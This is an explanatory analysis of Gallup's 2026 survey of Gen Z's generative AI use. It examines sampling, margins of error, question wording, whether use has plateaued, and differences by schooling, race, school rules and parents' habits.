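# Gen Z's use of AI in the 2026 Gallup survey: level use, and how users and non-users feel

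## Who was surveyed and what they were asked

Generation Z, or Gen Z, usually means people born between 1997 and 2012. In April 2026, the polling company Gallup reported that 51% of Americans in this generation, then aged 14 to 29, used generative artificial intelligence (AI) at least weekly, up from 47% a year earlier. Generative AI creates new content, such as text or images, from a user's instructions. Among school students, 56% used it at least weekly, compared with 48% of older members of the generation. Daily users also felt much better about AI than people who never use it, with 44% saying it makes them excited, compared with 4% of non-users.

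These figures come from Gallup's *The AI Paradox* (2026), which reports on a single web survey. They are all self-reported, and their reliability depends on who answered and how those people understood the questions.

### Gallup and its partners

Gallup sells research and advice to organizations. It has surveyed Gen Z with the Walton Family Foundation since 2023 (*Walton Family Foundation Gen Z Research*, 2026). GSV Ventures joined them for the 2025 and 2026 surveys on AI.

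The Walton Family Foundation belongs to the family behind Walmart, and education is one of its three fields of work. In May 2026 it announced more than $220 million in active grants for reading and mathematics in schools (Walton Family Foundation, 2026). One grantee is developing low-cost AI tools that diagnose reading difficulties, and another will give 4,000 math teachers coaching and AI-enabled tools. The education nonprofit Digital Promise (2026) also names the foundation among the funders of a $26 million program that pays for open datasets, benchmarks and models for classroom AI.

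GSV Ventures has a more direct financial stake. It has 82 digital learning companies in its portfolio, and its *GSV Impact* lists the use of AI to speed up learning and teaching among the firm's investment themes. The GSV name is also on a large education conference, the ASU+GSV Summit. According to the summit's *The Show of a Lifetime* (2025), its show of AI tools for education was due to open in San Diego on April 11, 2026, two days after the survey's release.

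Both partners presumably want AI in education to go well, but the results are mostly discouraging, since use barely changed and feelings got worse. The partners' interest is therefore unlikely to explain the headline numbers. It matters more for the advice at the end of the report, where Gallup urges employers and educators to offer structured AI engagement that builds competence. The survey did not test whether such engagement changes anyone's use or feelings, and the advice also fits the kind of work that one partner funds and the other invests in. Gallup does not state in its methodology note how the three organizations divided the choosing and wording of the questions.

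### How Gallup found 1,572 young people

The respondents came from or through the Gallup Panel, a standing group of about 100,000 adults who have agreed to take surveys. Nobody can volunteer for the panel. Gallup picks home addresses at random, or dials random landline and cellphone numbers, and invites the people it reaches. This makes it a probability-based panel, which means that Gallup starts from a list that covers the population, such as all household addresses, and every entry has a known chance of selection. An opt-in panel, by contrast, takes whoever signs up. The difference probably matters more than usual for a survey about AI, because people who look for online questionnaires are likely to be more comfortable with new software than other people.

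Gallup invites people to join its panel at random, but most decline. Gallup (2022) put the typical recruitment rate at about 10%, and the typical response rate for a 15-minute survey of adults, open for one week, at about 40%. Together, these rates suggest that about 4 in every 100 people Gallup first approaches would answer a given survey, before subtracting members who have left the panel. Members under 30 leave at above-average rates, and in a study on racial equality with 42% participation overall, Gallup found participation about 15 points lower among people aged 18 to 44. The methodology note for the 2026 AI survey doesn't give a response rate. A low rate would matter little if people who ignore surveys use AI about as much as those who answer them, but readers can't check this from the survey itself.

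Gallup ran the survey online from February 24 to March 4, 2026. It can mail paper questionnaires to panel members without internet access but did not do so here, so people who are offline could not take part. Few Americans under 30 are offline, so the effect on the results should be small. If anything, excluding them raises measured AI use.

Gallup stopped keeping children in the panel around 2012, so it reached 695 people aged 14 to 18 through adult members who had said they had at least one child aged 18 or younger at home. The other 877 respondents, aged 18 to 29, were panel members themselves. Gallup also divided the sample by schooling, into 656 K-12 students, who were still in high school or below, and 916 Gen Z adults, who had left school, whether or not they had gone on to college or work.

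### Weighting and margin of error

Gallup weighted the answers, counting some respondents as more than one person and others as less. For example, if young men without a degree made up 20% of the population but only 10% of the sample, each of their answers would count double. *The AI Paradox* doesn't list the characteristics Gallup used, but for another survey of the same age group, in May and June 2026, Gallup (2026) matched the sample to national figures on gender, age, race, Hispanic ethnicity, education and region. Gallup very likely did the same for the AI survey.

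Although weighting restores the balance between groups, it doesn't correct for differences within a group between people who answer surveys and people who don't. If the 19-year-old men who answer use AI more than those who don't, the weighted figure will still be too high.

It also makes the results somewhat less precise, which the published margins of error reflect. A margin of error is the range around a survey figure that allows for chance in who ended up in the sample. Gallup gives ±3.6 percentage points for the whole sample at 95% confidence, so the range for the 51% who use AI at least weekly is about 47% to 55%. If Gallup repeated the survey many times, about 95 in every 100 such ranges would contain the true figure for the population.

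For a simple random sample of *n* people, the margin for a share *p* is 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*), which is widest when *p* is 50%. With 1,572 people that comes to ±2.5 points. Gallup's figure is larger because it includes the effect of weighting, and working backward from it gives the size of the simple random sample that would have been equally precise:

| Group | Respondents | Margin for a simple random sample of that size | Published margin | Equally precise simple random sample |
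|---|---|---|---|---|
| All Gen Z | 1,572 | ±2.5 | ±3.6 | about 740 |
| K-12 students | 656 | ±3.8 | ±5.4 | about 330 |
| Gen Z adults | 916 | ±3.2 | ±4.6 | about 450 |

Gallup notes only that the margins are higher for smaller groups. Daily users are 22% of the sample and non-users 19%, or roughly 350 and 300 people. The same arithmetic puts the margin for each group at around ±8 points for percentages near 50%. Margins of this kind don't cover errors from refusals or question wording.

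### Reaching teenagers through their parents

Nearly all the K-12 students joined the sample through a parent, while nearly all the Gen Z adults answered as panel members. Any effect of recruiting students through parents will therefore look like a difference between students and adults.

Recruiting teenagers through their parents affects who takes part, because a teenager could answer only if a parent belonged to the panel and agreed to the request. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026), a Pew Research Center survey that also found teenagers through parents on a panel, therefore presents its results as applying to teens who live with their parents. Requiring parents' permission also reduces participation. *The Change From Passive to Active Parental Consent on Sample Composition* cites a meta-analysis of 11 studies in which 30 to 60% of young people took part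 when a parent had to actively agree, compared with 90 to 100% when they could take part unless a parent objected. In some of the research, boys, older teenagers, ethnic minorities and students with lower grades were among those underrepresented. Weighting can correct the share of boys, but Gallup does not usually weight by school grades.

According to the review *Sources of Error in Substance Use Prevalence Surveys*, several studies found that adolescents report less drinking and drug use when a parent is present at a household interview. *An exploration of the data collection methods utilised with children* summarizes work by Kann and colleagues, who found higher rates of risky behavior in a school survey than in a home survey and attributed the difference to privacy from parents.

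Teenagers have less reason to hide chatbot use than drug use, and a web questionnaire is easier to complete alone than an interview. But some AI use does break rules. In the same 2026 survey, 41% of students believed that most or all of their classmates use AI for schoolwork when they are not supposed to, according to the Walton Family Foundation's *Gen Z Resentment Toward AI Grows as Adoption Stagnates* (2026). A student who does so has some reason to underreport it if a parent might see the answer. Parents also seem to be unaware of some use. CBS News' *Teens are using AI frequently in their daily lives* reports Pew's finding that 64% of teens say they use chatbots, while 51% of parents say their teen does. Pew also recruited teenagers through their parents, so this method evidently does not stop most of them from reporting use.

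Gallup's figure for students is most likely somewhat too low. But it could be too high if parents who join survey panels are keener on AI than other parents, because Gallup found that teenagers use AI more when their parents do.

### The question about use

Gallup asked respondents, "In your daily life, how often, if at all, do you use artificial intelligence?" They chose between daily, weekly, monthly, once every few months and never. "At least weekly" combines the first two answers. People who chose "daily" are daily users, people who chose "never" are non-users, and everyone in between is an occasional user.

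The question asked about "artificial intelligence", but Gallup presents the results as being about generative AI, which it defines as technology that can create new content from a person's instructions, "such as writing, brainstorming or creating images". It is unclear from the report whether respondents saw that definition before they answered. This matters because almost everyone uses AI in the broad sense. According to iHeart's *AI Poll Finds Most People Don’t Realize They’re Using It* (2025), a Gallup-Telescope survey estimated that 99% of Americans had used at least one product with AI in it in the past week, and about two-thirds did not realize it. If Gen Z respondents had counted every such product, hardly anyone could have answered "never", but 19% did. Many of them must have had a narrower meaning in mind or not realized that other products they used contained AI.

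The best guess is that respondents took "AI" to mean chatbots. *How Gallup Developed Global Survey Questions About AI* (Lau and Nugroho, 2026) describes 48 test interviews for a different Gallup survey, conducted in Colombia, India, South Africa and the United Kingdom. When asked what AI meant to them, participants generally talked about chatbots and often left out search tools and smart home devices. None of the interviews took place in the United States, but there is no obvious reason to expect young Americans to think of AI differently.

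Gallup's question leaves unclear whether seeing the AI-written summaries above search results counts as using AI. The summaries more or less fit Gallup's definition of generative AI, but they appear whether or not anyone wants them. A teenager who sees several a day and never opens a chatbot could honestly answer either "daily" or "never". The questionnaire behind *What People See (and Miss) About Generative AI Risks* (2026) tells respondents to leave such summaries out when they list what they use generative AI for. It also asks about frequency over the past 30 days, whereas Gallup's question has no time window. Gallup's phrase "in your daily life" is also ambiguous. Its 2025 survey had a separate question about AI at work, and some employed respondents may have taken "daily life" to mean time outside work.

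These problems aren't unique to Gallup. *From Exposure to Adoption* (2026), a study of European workplaces, notes that researchers have no agreed measure of generative AI use and that workers can report only the tools they notice. Its survey question also covered more than generative AI, yet workers' answers had a correlation of 0.86 with the share of businesses using AI, across 303 combinations of industry and country. An imprecise question can apparently still put groups in roughly the right order, but the exact level, whether 45%, 51% or 60%, is more sensitive to what people count as AI use.

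Lau and Nugroho found the highest-frequency answer, "daily", too broad because it grouped people who use AI once a day with people who use it many times a day, and the two groups differed strongly in their habits and feelings about AI. Gallup split the category for its worldwide poll. The Gen Z survey kept the old scale, which at least makes its 2026 results comparable with those from 2025.

### The statements about feelings

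Gallup measured feelings with five statements that begin "Artificial intelligence makes me" and end with curious, anxious, angry, excited or hopeful. Respondents rated each on a five-point scale from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree". The published percentages combine "agree" and "strongly agree", so they don't distinguish mild feelings from intense ones. If 22% are reported as excited, the other 78% include people who chose "neither agree nor disagree" as well as those who disagreed.

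Separate statements let a person agree with several. In the test interviews, participants objected when they had to choose between "hopeful" and "worried"; one woman in India called herself 70% hopeful and 30% worried. A harder problem is that people may mean different things by "AI" when they answer about use and about feelings. Someone could count only ChatGPT when reporting their use, but be thinking of layoffs or faked videos when they say AI makes them angry.

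The question on use and four of the five statements also appeared in the March 2025 survey covered in Gallup's *How American Youth View and Use Artificial Intelligence*. The statement on curiosity is new (Gallup, *Gen Z's AI Adoption Steady, but Skepticism Climbs*, 2026). The two surveys form a repeated cross-section, in which researchers ask the same questions of a fresh sample each year. This design can show that a group has changed but not which people changed, because it does not follow individuals from one year to the next. For example, excitement among daily users fell by 18 points between the surveys, but the published figures do not show whether the daily users of 2025 became less excited or whether less enthusiastic people took up daily use.

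## Use in 2025 and 2026: how firm is the plateau?

The claim that Gen Z's use of AI has leveled off comes from comparing two surveys. Gallup ran the earlier one from March 6 to 13, 2025, with 3,465 people aged 13 to 28, including 1,460 aged 13 to 18 whom it reached through their parents. The 2026 survey used the same method and question but had fewer than half as many respondents.

| How often people use AI | 2025 | 2026 |
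|---|---|---|
| Daily | 19% | 22% |
| Weekly | 28% | 29% |
| Less often | about 32% | 31% (11% monthly, 20% every few months) |
| Never | about 21% | 19% |
| **At least weekly** | **47%** | **51%** |

The two approximate figures for 2025 follow from Gallup's finding that 79% used AI at all. All the changes are small and in the direction of more use.

The comparison has two strengths. Both surveys took place in late winter, while schools were in session, so holidays can't explain a difference between them. Errors that stay the same from year to year cancel out. For example, if people who join Gallup's panel use AI more than people who refuse, both percentages are too high, but the change between them may still be about right.

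Respondents may not have understood "AI" to mean the same thing in both years. Gallup's 2025 report describes generative AI as technology that finds patterns in large amounts of data to create new output, and the 2026 report describes it differently. Even if respondents saw neither description, some may have started counting more products as AI without changing their habits.

### Could the rise be due to chance?

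The 2025 figure has a margin of error of ±2.4 points and the 2026 figure one of ±3.6. The difference between them has a larger margin than either, because chance may have pushed one figure down and the other up. The standard formula, as given in the U.S. Census Bureau's *Comparing American Community Survey (ACS) Estimates Using Margins of Error*, is to square the two margins, add them and take the square root:

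√(2.4² + 3.6²) = √18.72 ≈ 4.3

The rise from 47% to 51% is 4 points, just under the 4.3 needed for statistical significance at the usual 95% level. The true change could plausibly be anything from zero to a rise of about 8 points. Rounding adds a little more doubt, since the unrounded rise could be anywhere between 3 and 5 points. But Gallup, which has the unrounded numbers, calls the two years "statistically similar".

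That is a fair description of the test, but it does not show that use stayed the same. A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if nothing had changed. Data that would not be surprising are consistent with no change, but also with many other possibilities. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, a statistics guide for biologists, notes that around half of research papers wrongly treat a non-significant result as proof of no effect. Gallup observed a rise of 4 points, which is still the best single estimate. A true rise of 8 points fits the data as well as no rise, because both are 4 points away from what Gallup observed.

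To show that use was flat, Gallup would have to decide how large a change would matter, and then rule out any change that large or larger. Halsey describes an equivalence test for this, in which the 90% range for the change must fall entirely within the chosen limits. Here that range is about 0.4 to 7.6 points, so anyone who thinks a 5-point rise in a year would matter can't conclude from these surveys that use was flat. That conclusion would require treating rises of more than 7 points as too small to matter.

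The 90% range doesn't include zero, so the data weakly suggest a rise. If use hadn't changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would still occur about 7% of the time. Halsey gives a formula for converting this probability into the strongest reasonable case for a change, and it shows that the data are at most about twice as likely if use changed as if it didn't. By a common rule of thumb, which Halsey cites for evidence of no effect, evidence is moderate only if this ratio is at least 3.

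The size of the 2026 sample also matters more than the reporting suggests. If the 2026 survey had been as precise as the 2025 one, the margin of error on the difference would have been about 3.4 points. The same 4-point rise would then have been statistically significant, and Gallup could hardly have called use unchanged. With its actual samples, Gallup would miss a true 4-point rise slightly more than half the time. The rise would need to be about 6 points for Gallup to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

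The share using AI at least weekly also rose in most of the groups that Gallup reports separately. It rose from 42% to 47% among White respondents, from 45% to 52% among Hispanic respondents and from 52% to 57% among Black respondents, but fell from 65% to about 60% among Asian respondents. It rose from 51% to 54% among men and boys and from 44% to 50% among women and girls. These breakdowns add little evidence of a real rise, because they sort the same respondents in different ways. The 6-point rise among women and girls is about as large as its margin of error, but one result like that is unsurprising among this many groups.

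### The same generation, one year older

Gallup defines Gen Z by year of birth, so the group was a year older in 2026. The sample lost its 13-year-olds and gained 29-year-olds. This could affect the comparison with 2025, because use varied with age that year: 41% of middle school students, 53% of high school students and 45% of Gen Z adults used AI at least weekly. Gallup's *Preparing the Heartland for an AI Future* (2025), which covers 20 states in the Midwest and the South, shows the same pattern with high school students further ahead, at 36%, 55% and 40%. The two surveys may share some respondents, so they may not be fully independent evidence.

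The change in ages makes almost no difference to the figure for Gen Z as a whole. Each year of age is about one-sixteenth of the generation. If 13-year-olds used AI at the middle school rate of 41% and 29-year-olds at the adult rate of 45%, replacing the younger group with the older one would raise the overall figure by 4/16 of a percentage point, or 0.25.

The effect is larger among K-12 students because the youngest students left the sample and nobody with similarly low use replaced them. The 13-year-olds were probably about a fifth of the students in 2025. Removing them would have raised the student average by about 2 points even if use had stayed the same at every age.

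The 2025 report gives separate figures for middle and high school students, so their combined figure must lie between 41% and 53%. In 2026, 56% of K-12 students used AI at least weekly, a rise of between 3 and 15 points.

The overall 2025 figure of 47% implies that students were at about 51%, since adults were at 45% and school students make up roughly a third of people aged 13 to 28. That suggests a rise of about 5 points among students by 2026, of which about 2 come from 13-year-olds no longer being included. The remaining 3 points match a more direct comparison between high school students in 2025 (53%) and all students in 2026 (56%), nearly all of whom were old enough for high school.

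Neither a 3-point nor a 5-point rise among students is statistically significant, because the margin on the difference is about 6.3 points (Gallup's margins for students were ±3.3 points in 2025 and ±5.4 in 2026). Among Gen Z adults, at least weekly use rose from 45% to 48%, which is also within the margin on the difference of about 5.7 points. Students and adults therefore seem to have changed by similar amounts once age is taken into account, but neither group's results alone are enough to establish a rise.

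### Unchanged, slowing or slightly up

Gallup and its partner, the Walton Family Foundation, described the four-point increase in at least weekly use differently. Gallup's report calls this use "essentially unchanged" and says that adoption is "plateauing", and a Gallup article refers to "a steady 51%". The foundation's press release says that growth had "slowed to a crawl" and calls this stagnation, but still treats the four points as a real rise.

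News outlets divided along similar lines. Semafor's *American Gen Zers are growing more uneasy about AI* (2026) reported that slightly more of Gen Z were using AI, while K-12 Dive reported that adoption was slowing. Axios' *Gen Z's fading AI hype* (2026) called use largely unchanged, and Gizmodo's *Gen Z’s Use of AI Is Plateauing as Youth Feel Less Hopeful* said there had been no decline but also no increase. Semafor's wording is closest to the best estimate, although it doesn't mention that the rise could be due to chance. Gizmodo's is the hardest to defend, because the measured figure rose and the survey can't rule out a rise twice as large.

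The Walton Family Foundation's tone also changed a lot in a year. *Gen Z Is Using AI* (2025), its press release for the earlier survey, presented 47% as a sign that Gen Z was "diving headfirst into the AI era". A year later, the foundation presented 51% as a sign of stagnation. The two descriptions don't strictly conflict, because the first is about the level of use and the second is about its growth. But the level was much the same in both years, and readers who saw only the two headlines could easily think that use had fallen.

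Zach Hrynowski, a senior education researcher at Gallup, said in an interview for Walsh's *Frustration, Skepticism* (2026) that use had stayed "pretty much steady" even though schools and workplaces were adopting AI more. As an explanation, he suggested that young people feel they have to be familiar with the technology for their education and work, even if it makes them nervous or angry. He told Axios that the plateau reflects a reluctant acceptance that AI is here to stay.

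This is a plausible account of why use did not fall as feelings got worse. It would fit a small rise in use just as well, so it doesn't help determine whether use was flat. Gallup's report contrasts Gen Z with the wider workforce, where AI use was growing, and argues that adoption among young people "is not growing on its own". That argument depends on use being flat, and the survey is too imprecise to support it.

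### Has growth slowed?

A slowdown is a drop in the rate of growth, so measuring one takes data from at least three points in time. Neither of Gallup's two reports on AI gives a comparable figure for use before March 2025, so the Gallup data alone can't show that use grew faster before then.

The Walton Family Foundation commissioned earlier student polls from a different company, Impact Research. The first, published in March 2023, showed that 22% of students used ChatGPT at least weekly (Walton Family Foundation, 2023). By early July, a quarter of students aged 12 to 18 used it at least weekly and half had never used it, according to Education Week (2023). Stryker and Savir (2024) reported in *Nationwide poll findings* that 48% of students in the same age range used AI chatbots at least weekly in May 2024.

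These results and Gallup's figures for students, roughly 51% in 2025 and 56% in 2026, come from two different pollsters, and the questions changed from ChatGPT to AI chatbots to AI in general. Together they look like rapid growth that flattened out around 2024, but the biggest jump, from 25% to 48%, came when the question widened from a single product to a whole class of products. Some of that jump is probably real, but the polls can't show how much.

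A simpler comparison with earlier years also suggests that growth has slowed. ChatGPT came out in November 2022, and very few young people can have been using generative AI every week before then. To reach 47% by March 2025, at least weekly use must have grown by an average of about 20 points a year. Over the following year it grew by about 4 points, and probably by no more than 8. Some respondents may count older technology such as voice assistants as AI, which would put the starting point above zero. But even from a starting point of 10%, the average would have been about 16 points a year.

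The press release is therefore very likely right that growth has slowed, at least compared with the first two years after ChatGPT's release. The Gallup surveys don't show that growth has stopped, or when it slowed. It may already have been slow by the 2025 survey.

Another survey would help a great deal. Pew Research Center's *5 key things to know about the margin of error*, which is about election polls, explains that a series of polls moving in the same direction can be evidence of a real trend even if each change is within the margin of error. If Gallup found 55% in 2027, with the same precision as in 2026, the rise since 2025 would be 8 points, with a margin of error of 4.3 points. The steady figures of 2025 and 2026 would then look like part of a slow climb. If Gallup found 50%, a plateau would be much more convincing.

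### What a plateau would mean

Gallup doesn't define "plateau". The word could refer to how many people use AI, how often they use it, or a limit that use has reached, and the evidence is different for each.

The share of Gen Z who use AI at all comes closest to a plateau. It rose by about 2 points, as non-users fell from about 21% to 19%. The margin of error on that change is about 3.4 points, so an increase of more than about 5 points is unlikely. The margin is narrower than for at least weekly use because the percentages are further from 50%. Some people may still have started using AI while others stopped, which the surveys couldn't detect because they didn't follow individuals. Someone who tried ChatGPT in 2024 and then stopped using it would probably answer "never" when Gallup asks how often they use AI in daily life, so the share who have ever tried AI is probably higher than the 79%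 in the 2025 press release.

The evidence of a plateau is weaker for frequency of use. The share of users who use AI at least weekly rose from about 59% in 2025 to 63% in 2026, and the share who use it daily rose from about 24% to 27%. These increases could be due to chance, but they don't support Gallup's statement that Gen Z's relationship with AI is "stabilizing but not deepening". The survey also can't show whether people who already use AI every day are using it more, because it has only one answer for daily use.

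There is little reason to think that use has reached a ceiling. Half of Gen Z still uses AI less than weekly or not at all. In Gallup's 2025 data for the 20 Heartland states, 66% of students whose schools clearly permitted AI used it at least weekly, compared with 44% of those whose schools banned it or had no official policy. Permission may not be the cause, because the groups could differ in other ways, but the result shows that weekly use can go well above 51% among people of this age.

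The difference matters most for predictions. Gizmodo linked the plateau to a warning that demand for AI might fall short of what technology companies expect as they spend billions of dollars on new capacity. A lasting limit on young people's use would make that spending a concern. But Gallup's evidence covers only one interval of less than a year, during which use probably rose slightly.

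## School students and adults

Gallup's 2026 survey found that 56% of Gen Z K-12 students used AI at least weekly, compared with 48% of Gen Z adults. Combining the two groups' published margins of error, as for the change between years, gives a margin of about 7.1 points on this 8-point gap. The gap is therefore only just statistically significant, and its true size could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 15 points.

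Gallup found the same 8-point gap between high school students and adults in the larger 2025 survey, which makes chance a less likely explanation. Middle school students used AI less than either group, so use doesn't simply fall with age.

Students are also less worried about AI's effect on learning. K-12 Dive reported that 74% of students in the 2026 survey thought AI that completes tasks faster was likely to make learning more difficult, compared with 83% of adults. The margin of error on that 9-point gap is about 6 points, so the evidence for it is stronger than for the gap in use. Students' lower worry could be a reason for their greater use of AI or a result of it.

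### Differences by race and sex

In both years, Asian and Black respondents reported the most use and White respondents the least, and men and boys reported more use than women and girls. Gallup doesn't publish margins of error for these groups, so the ones below are rough estimates. They assume that the sample matches the generation, which is about half White, a quarter Hispanic, 14% Black and 6% Asian, and that weighting reduces precision equally for every group.

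| Groups compared | Gap in 2025 | Estimated margin | Gap in 2026 | Estimated margin |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian and White | 23 points | ±10 | 13 points | ±15 |
| Black and White | 10 points | ±7 | 10 points | ±11 |
| Hispanic and White | 3 points | ±6 | 5 points | ±9 |
| Male and female | 7 points | ±5 | 4 points | ±7 |

None of the 2026 gaps is larger than its margin of error, so the 2026 survey alone can't establish any of them. The larger 2025 sample gives better evidence that Asian and Black members of Gen Z use AI more than White members, and that men and boys use it more than women and girls. The gap between Hispanic and White respondents is too small to rely on in either year. The apparent narrowing of the gap between Asian and White respondents is also unreliable, because the 2026 figure probably comes from only about 100 Asian respondents.

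A Pew Research Center study supports part of this pattern. It found large gaps between Black and Hispanic teens and their peers in relying on chatbots for schoolwork, as described in *New study reveals how dependent Black and Hispanic teens are on AI* (Caldwell, 2026). For Hispanic teens, the gap is clearer than in Gallup's figures, perhaps because schoolwork is only one kind of use.

Race explains very little of the gap between students and adults. Younger Americans are somewhat less likely to be White, but even if the White share were 5 percentage points lower among students than adults, the student figure would rise by less than half a point.

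### Who the adults are

"Gen Z adults" includes college students, workers, and people who are neither studying nor employed. The 2026 report gives one figure for all of them, 48%, but other surveys suggest that it averages quite different groups.

College students' use of AI is similar to that of school students. Gallup's *AI Is Routine for College Students, Despite Campus Limits* covers an October 2025 survey of about 3,800 students by Gallup and the Lumina Foundation, a funder of higher education. Of these students, 57% used AI for coursework at least weekly, including about one in five who used it daily. Only 13% never used it for schoolwork, according to the foundation's announcement in Price (2026), *Most College Students Use AI, Even as Institutions Lag on Clear Policies*.

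The 57% isn't strictly comparable with the Gen Z figures. The students came from an opt-in panel rather than a probability-based one, and they were aged 18 to 59. The question also covered only coursework, so the figure leaves out students whose weekly AI use is for other things.

With those cautions, the adult average of 48% can be roughly split between college students and everyone else. About three in ten Americans aged 18 to 29 are in college. If 57% of them use AI at least weekly, the figure for other Gen Z adults must be about 44%. The main divide would then be between people in education, at 56% or 57%, and people outside it.

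A different split of the 2026 data is consistent with this. The Up and Up's *ai anxiety core 🫠*, a newsletter article whose author receives support from the Walton Family Foundation, reports that people aged 14 to 21 use AI more regularly than those aged 22 and over. Most undergraduates are in the younger group.

The most likely reason is that school and college regularly assign tasks that chatbots can help with, such as explaining a topic, checking answers or revising an essay. According to CBS News, Pew found that 54% of teens had used chatbots for help with schoolwork. Since 64% had used chatbots at all, most teenage users must have used them for schoolwork. The College Board, which runs the SAT, put the share of high school students who use generative AI for schoolwork at 84% in October 2025. Use may also have grown more among school students, since *Student use of AI for homework rises*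 (eSchool News, 2026) reports that a recent increase in homework use came mostly from middle and high schools.

In 2025, Gallup found that 59% of Gen Z adults used AI at least monthly, but only 30% used it that often for work. Among workers, 29% said that AI did not exist for their work. Among those with a bachelor's degree, 45% used AI for work at least monthly, compared with 27% of those with only a high school diploma and 25% of those with some college but no bachelor's degree. This suggests that the kind of job matters more than years of education, since a bachelor's degree often leads to office work.

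Students may also use AI more because they first used it at school. Most people who were 22 or older in early 2026 had finished high school before ChatGPT came out, so they formed their study habits without it. If habits are the main reason, use among adults should rise as today's students grow up, but if tasks are, many of those students will use AI less after they leave education. Two surveys a year apart can't show which explanation matters more, and both may be partly right.

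### Rules and access in schools

Schools changed a great deal between the two Gallup surveys, at least as students described them.

| What K-12 students reported | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Their school has rules about AI | 51% | 74% |
| They can access AI tools on school computers | 36% | 49% |
| They may use AI for schoolwork (only students whose school has rules) | 55% | 65% |
| Their school provides AI tools for schoolwork | not asked | 28% |

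The 65% figure for permission covers only the students who reported rules, about three quarters of the total, although Walsh presents it as applying to all students. It also includes students who said that permission depends on the teacher or the assignment. Multiplying the share of students who reported rules by the share of those with permission gives the proportion of all students with explicit permission, which was 28% in 2025 (0.51 × 0.55) and about 48% in 2026 (0.74 × 0.65). This is a rise of about 20 points, twice the rise in the published percentages.

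It is unclear whether this raised use. In Gallup's 2025 data for the 20 Heartland states, the share of students using AI at least weekly was 22 points higher among those with clear permission than among the rest. If permission caused that whole difference, extending it to another 20% of students would raise use by about 4 points. Student use rose by about 3 points after allowing for age, with a margin of error of about 6 points, which is consistent with either the full effect or none.

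The new rules can't be the main reason students use AI more than adults. High school students were already 8 points ahead in 2025, when few students had explicit permission.

Age and wealth might also explain why permission and use go together, even if permission had no effect. In 2025, Gallup found that 54% of high school students reported AI rules, compared with 45% of middle school students, and high school students use AI more in any case. In counties with a median household income of at least $95,000, 66% of students reported rules and 39% said their school allowed AI, compared with 34% and 15% in counties below $55,000. Students in richer counties may also have better devices at home, or parents who use AI at work.

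Schools could also be writing rules because their students already use AI. Gallup's Zach Hrynowski gave Walsh this reason for having a policy: "you better get one in place, because the students are using [AI]". And since the survey relies on students to describe the rules, those who use AI often may be more likely to know them.

However, rules probably do have some effect. In 2025, 47% of K-12 students told Gallup that they had wanted to use AI for schoolwork but were unsure whether they were allowed to. Some presumably decided against it, and a clear rule would have settled the question. Hrynowski also said that adoption is higher when a teacher shows students a good way to learn with AI. Britebound's *Teens and the AI Future* (2026), a survey of 3,000 students in grades 7 to 12, similarly links teacher encouragement to using AI for learning. But teachers may give more encouragement to students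 who are already interested, so this finding has the same weakness.

It is less clear why so many schools permit AI without providing it. Hrynowski suggested that schools that can't afford licenses for everyone might let students use a free chatbot or a family subscription. This is plausible, but Gallup found in 2026 that students from lower-income households were more likely than others to say their school provided AI tools. They were also more likely to say they could use AI for schoolwork, which looks like a reversal of the 2025 pattern. The two results aren't directly comparable, though, because the 2025 figures are for rich and poor counties, not households. Students from lower-income households were also the least likely to report any rules, and Gallup asked about permission only if students reported rules.

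### Rules at college and at work

College students' use varies even more with their college's rules. In the Lumina survey, 42% said their college discouraged AI and 11% said theirs prohibited it. According to Price, 48% of students used AI weekly at colleges that discouraged it, and 27% did at colleges that prohibited it. If those figures include daily users, about 70% of the other students must use AI at least weekly for the overall figure to be 57%.

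Gallup's *The State of Higher Education 2026* (2026) concludes that colleges' positions on AI "influence how often students use it". The survey can't establish that, and its results suggest another explanation. Business, technology and engineering students use AI the most. Semafor's *US college students using AI despite school restrictions* (2026) reports that 70% of business majors use it at least weekly. Gallup also found that most students in business and technology programs say their college encourages AI. A student's field could therefore affect both how much they use AI and how they describe their college's policy, since courses at the same college may have different rules.

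Students' reasons for avoiding AI are better evidence that rules matter. Of those who avoid it, 68% cited rules that discourage or prohibit it, according to Price, and only 14% said they didn't know how to use it. But 74% called it unethical or a form of cheating. Many of these students might avoid AI regardless of the rules, and people who regard it as cheating may be quicker to assume that their college forbids it. Rules also have limited power, since some students use AI every week despite a ban.

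The differences are even larger among workers. In 2025, Gallup looked at Gen Z workers whose employers did not prohibit AI. Where the employer's AI policy was "extremely clear", 55% used AI for work at least weekly, compared with 26% to 44% where the policy was less clear and 13% where there was no policy.

The 55% comes from a small group. Gallup reports in one place that 11% of all workers had extremely clear policies, and in another that this was 11% of workers whose employers had any rules. The group would have had about 200 people under the first description and fewer than 100 under the second. Even so, the 42-point gap between 55% and 13% is too large to be due to chance.

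Differences between jobs are a more serious problem. A software company has more reason to write an AI policy than a restaurant, and its staff would use AI more even without one. Gallup partly addressed this by looking only at workers who said AI was available for their work, and the pattern remained. That excludes jobs with no use for AI, but the comparison still includes both people who could use it all day and people who might need it once a month. Gallup nevertheless put policies first among the measures likely to encourage young people to use AI. To test whether policies increase use, researchers could follow the same workers before and after their employer introduced one, and compare them with workers in similar jobs whose employer did not.

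### Parents and income

In the 2026 survey, Gallup found that 80% of students whose parent used AI daily used it at least weekly themselves, compared with 26% of students whose parent never used it. This 54-point gap is the widest in the survey. Gallup doesn't say how many students were in each group. If each group had a fifth of the students, the margin of error on the gap would be about 14 points, so chance alone would not explain it.

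Parents could affect their children's use by showing them what AI can do, paying for a subscription or setting rules at home. In the survey, 59% of students told Gallup that they had discussed AI with their parents, but these conversations were more often about AI's effect on the world (83%) or the risks of relying on it too much (79%) than about how to use it in everyday life (57%).

A teenager might also introduce a parent to ChatGPT, or both might use AI because the family has good computers and an interest in technology. Part of the gap could come from the wording of the question. If one family counts reading the AI summaries above search results as using AI and another doesn't, parent and child in the first family will both report more use, even if the two families behave the same way.

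Diliberti (2026), in *Higher-Income Parents Use AI More*, reports on RAND surveys of about 1,000 parents and 1,800 teens aged 12 to 18, which tracked changes from 2025 to 2026. Higher-income parents used AI more than lower-income parents and encouraged their teens to use it more. RAND states in its main summary that parents' habits and encouragement "are contributing" to an income gap in teens' use of AI for schoolwork, but in a shorter description on the same page that they "could contribute". The second wording is safer because surveys of this kind can't separate the effect of encouragement from the other effects of a higher income.

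Prothero (2026), in *Do Parents Encourage Kids to Use AI for Schoolwork?*, says that teens seem to be internalizing what their parents tell them about AI. Parents may also be responding to their children, since a parent whose teenager already uses AI sensibly has more reason to encourage it.

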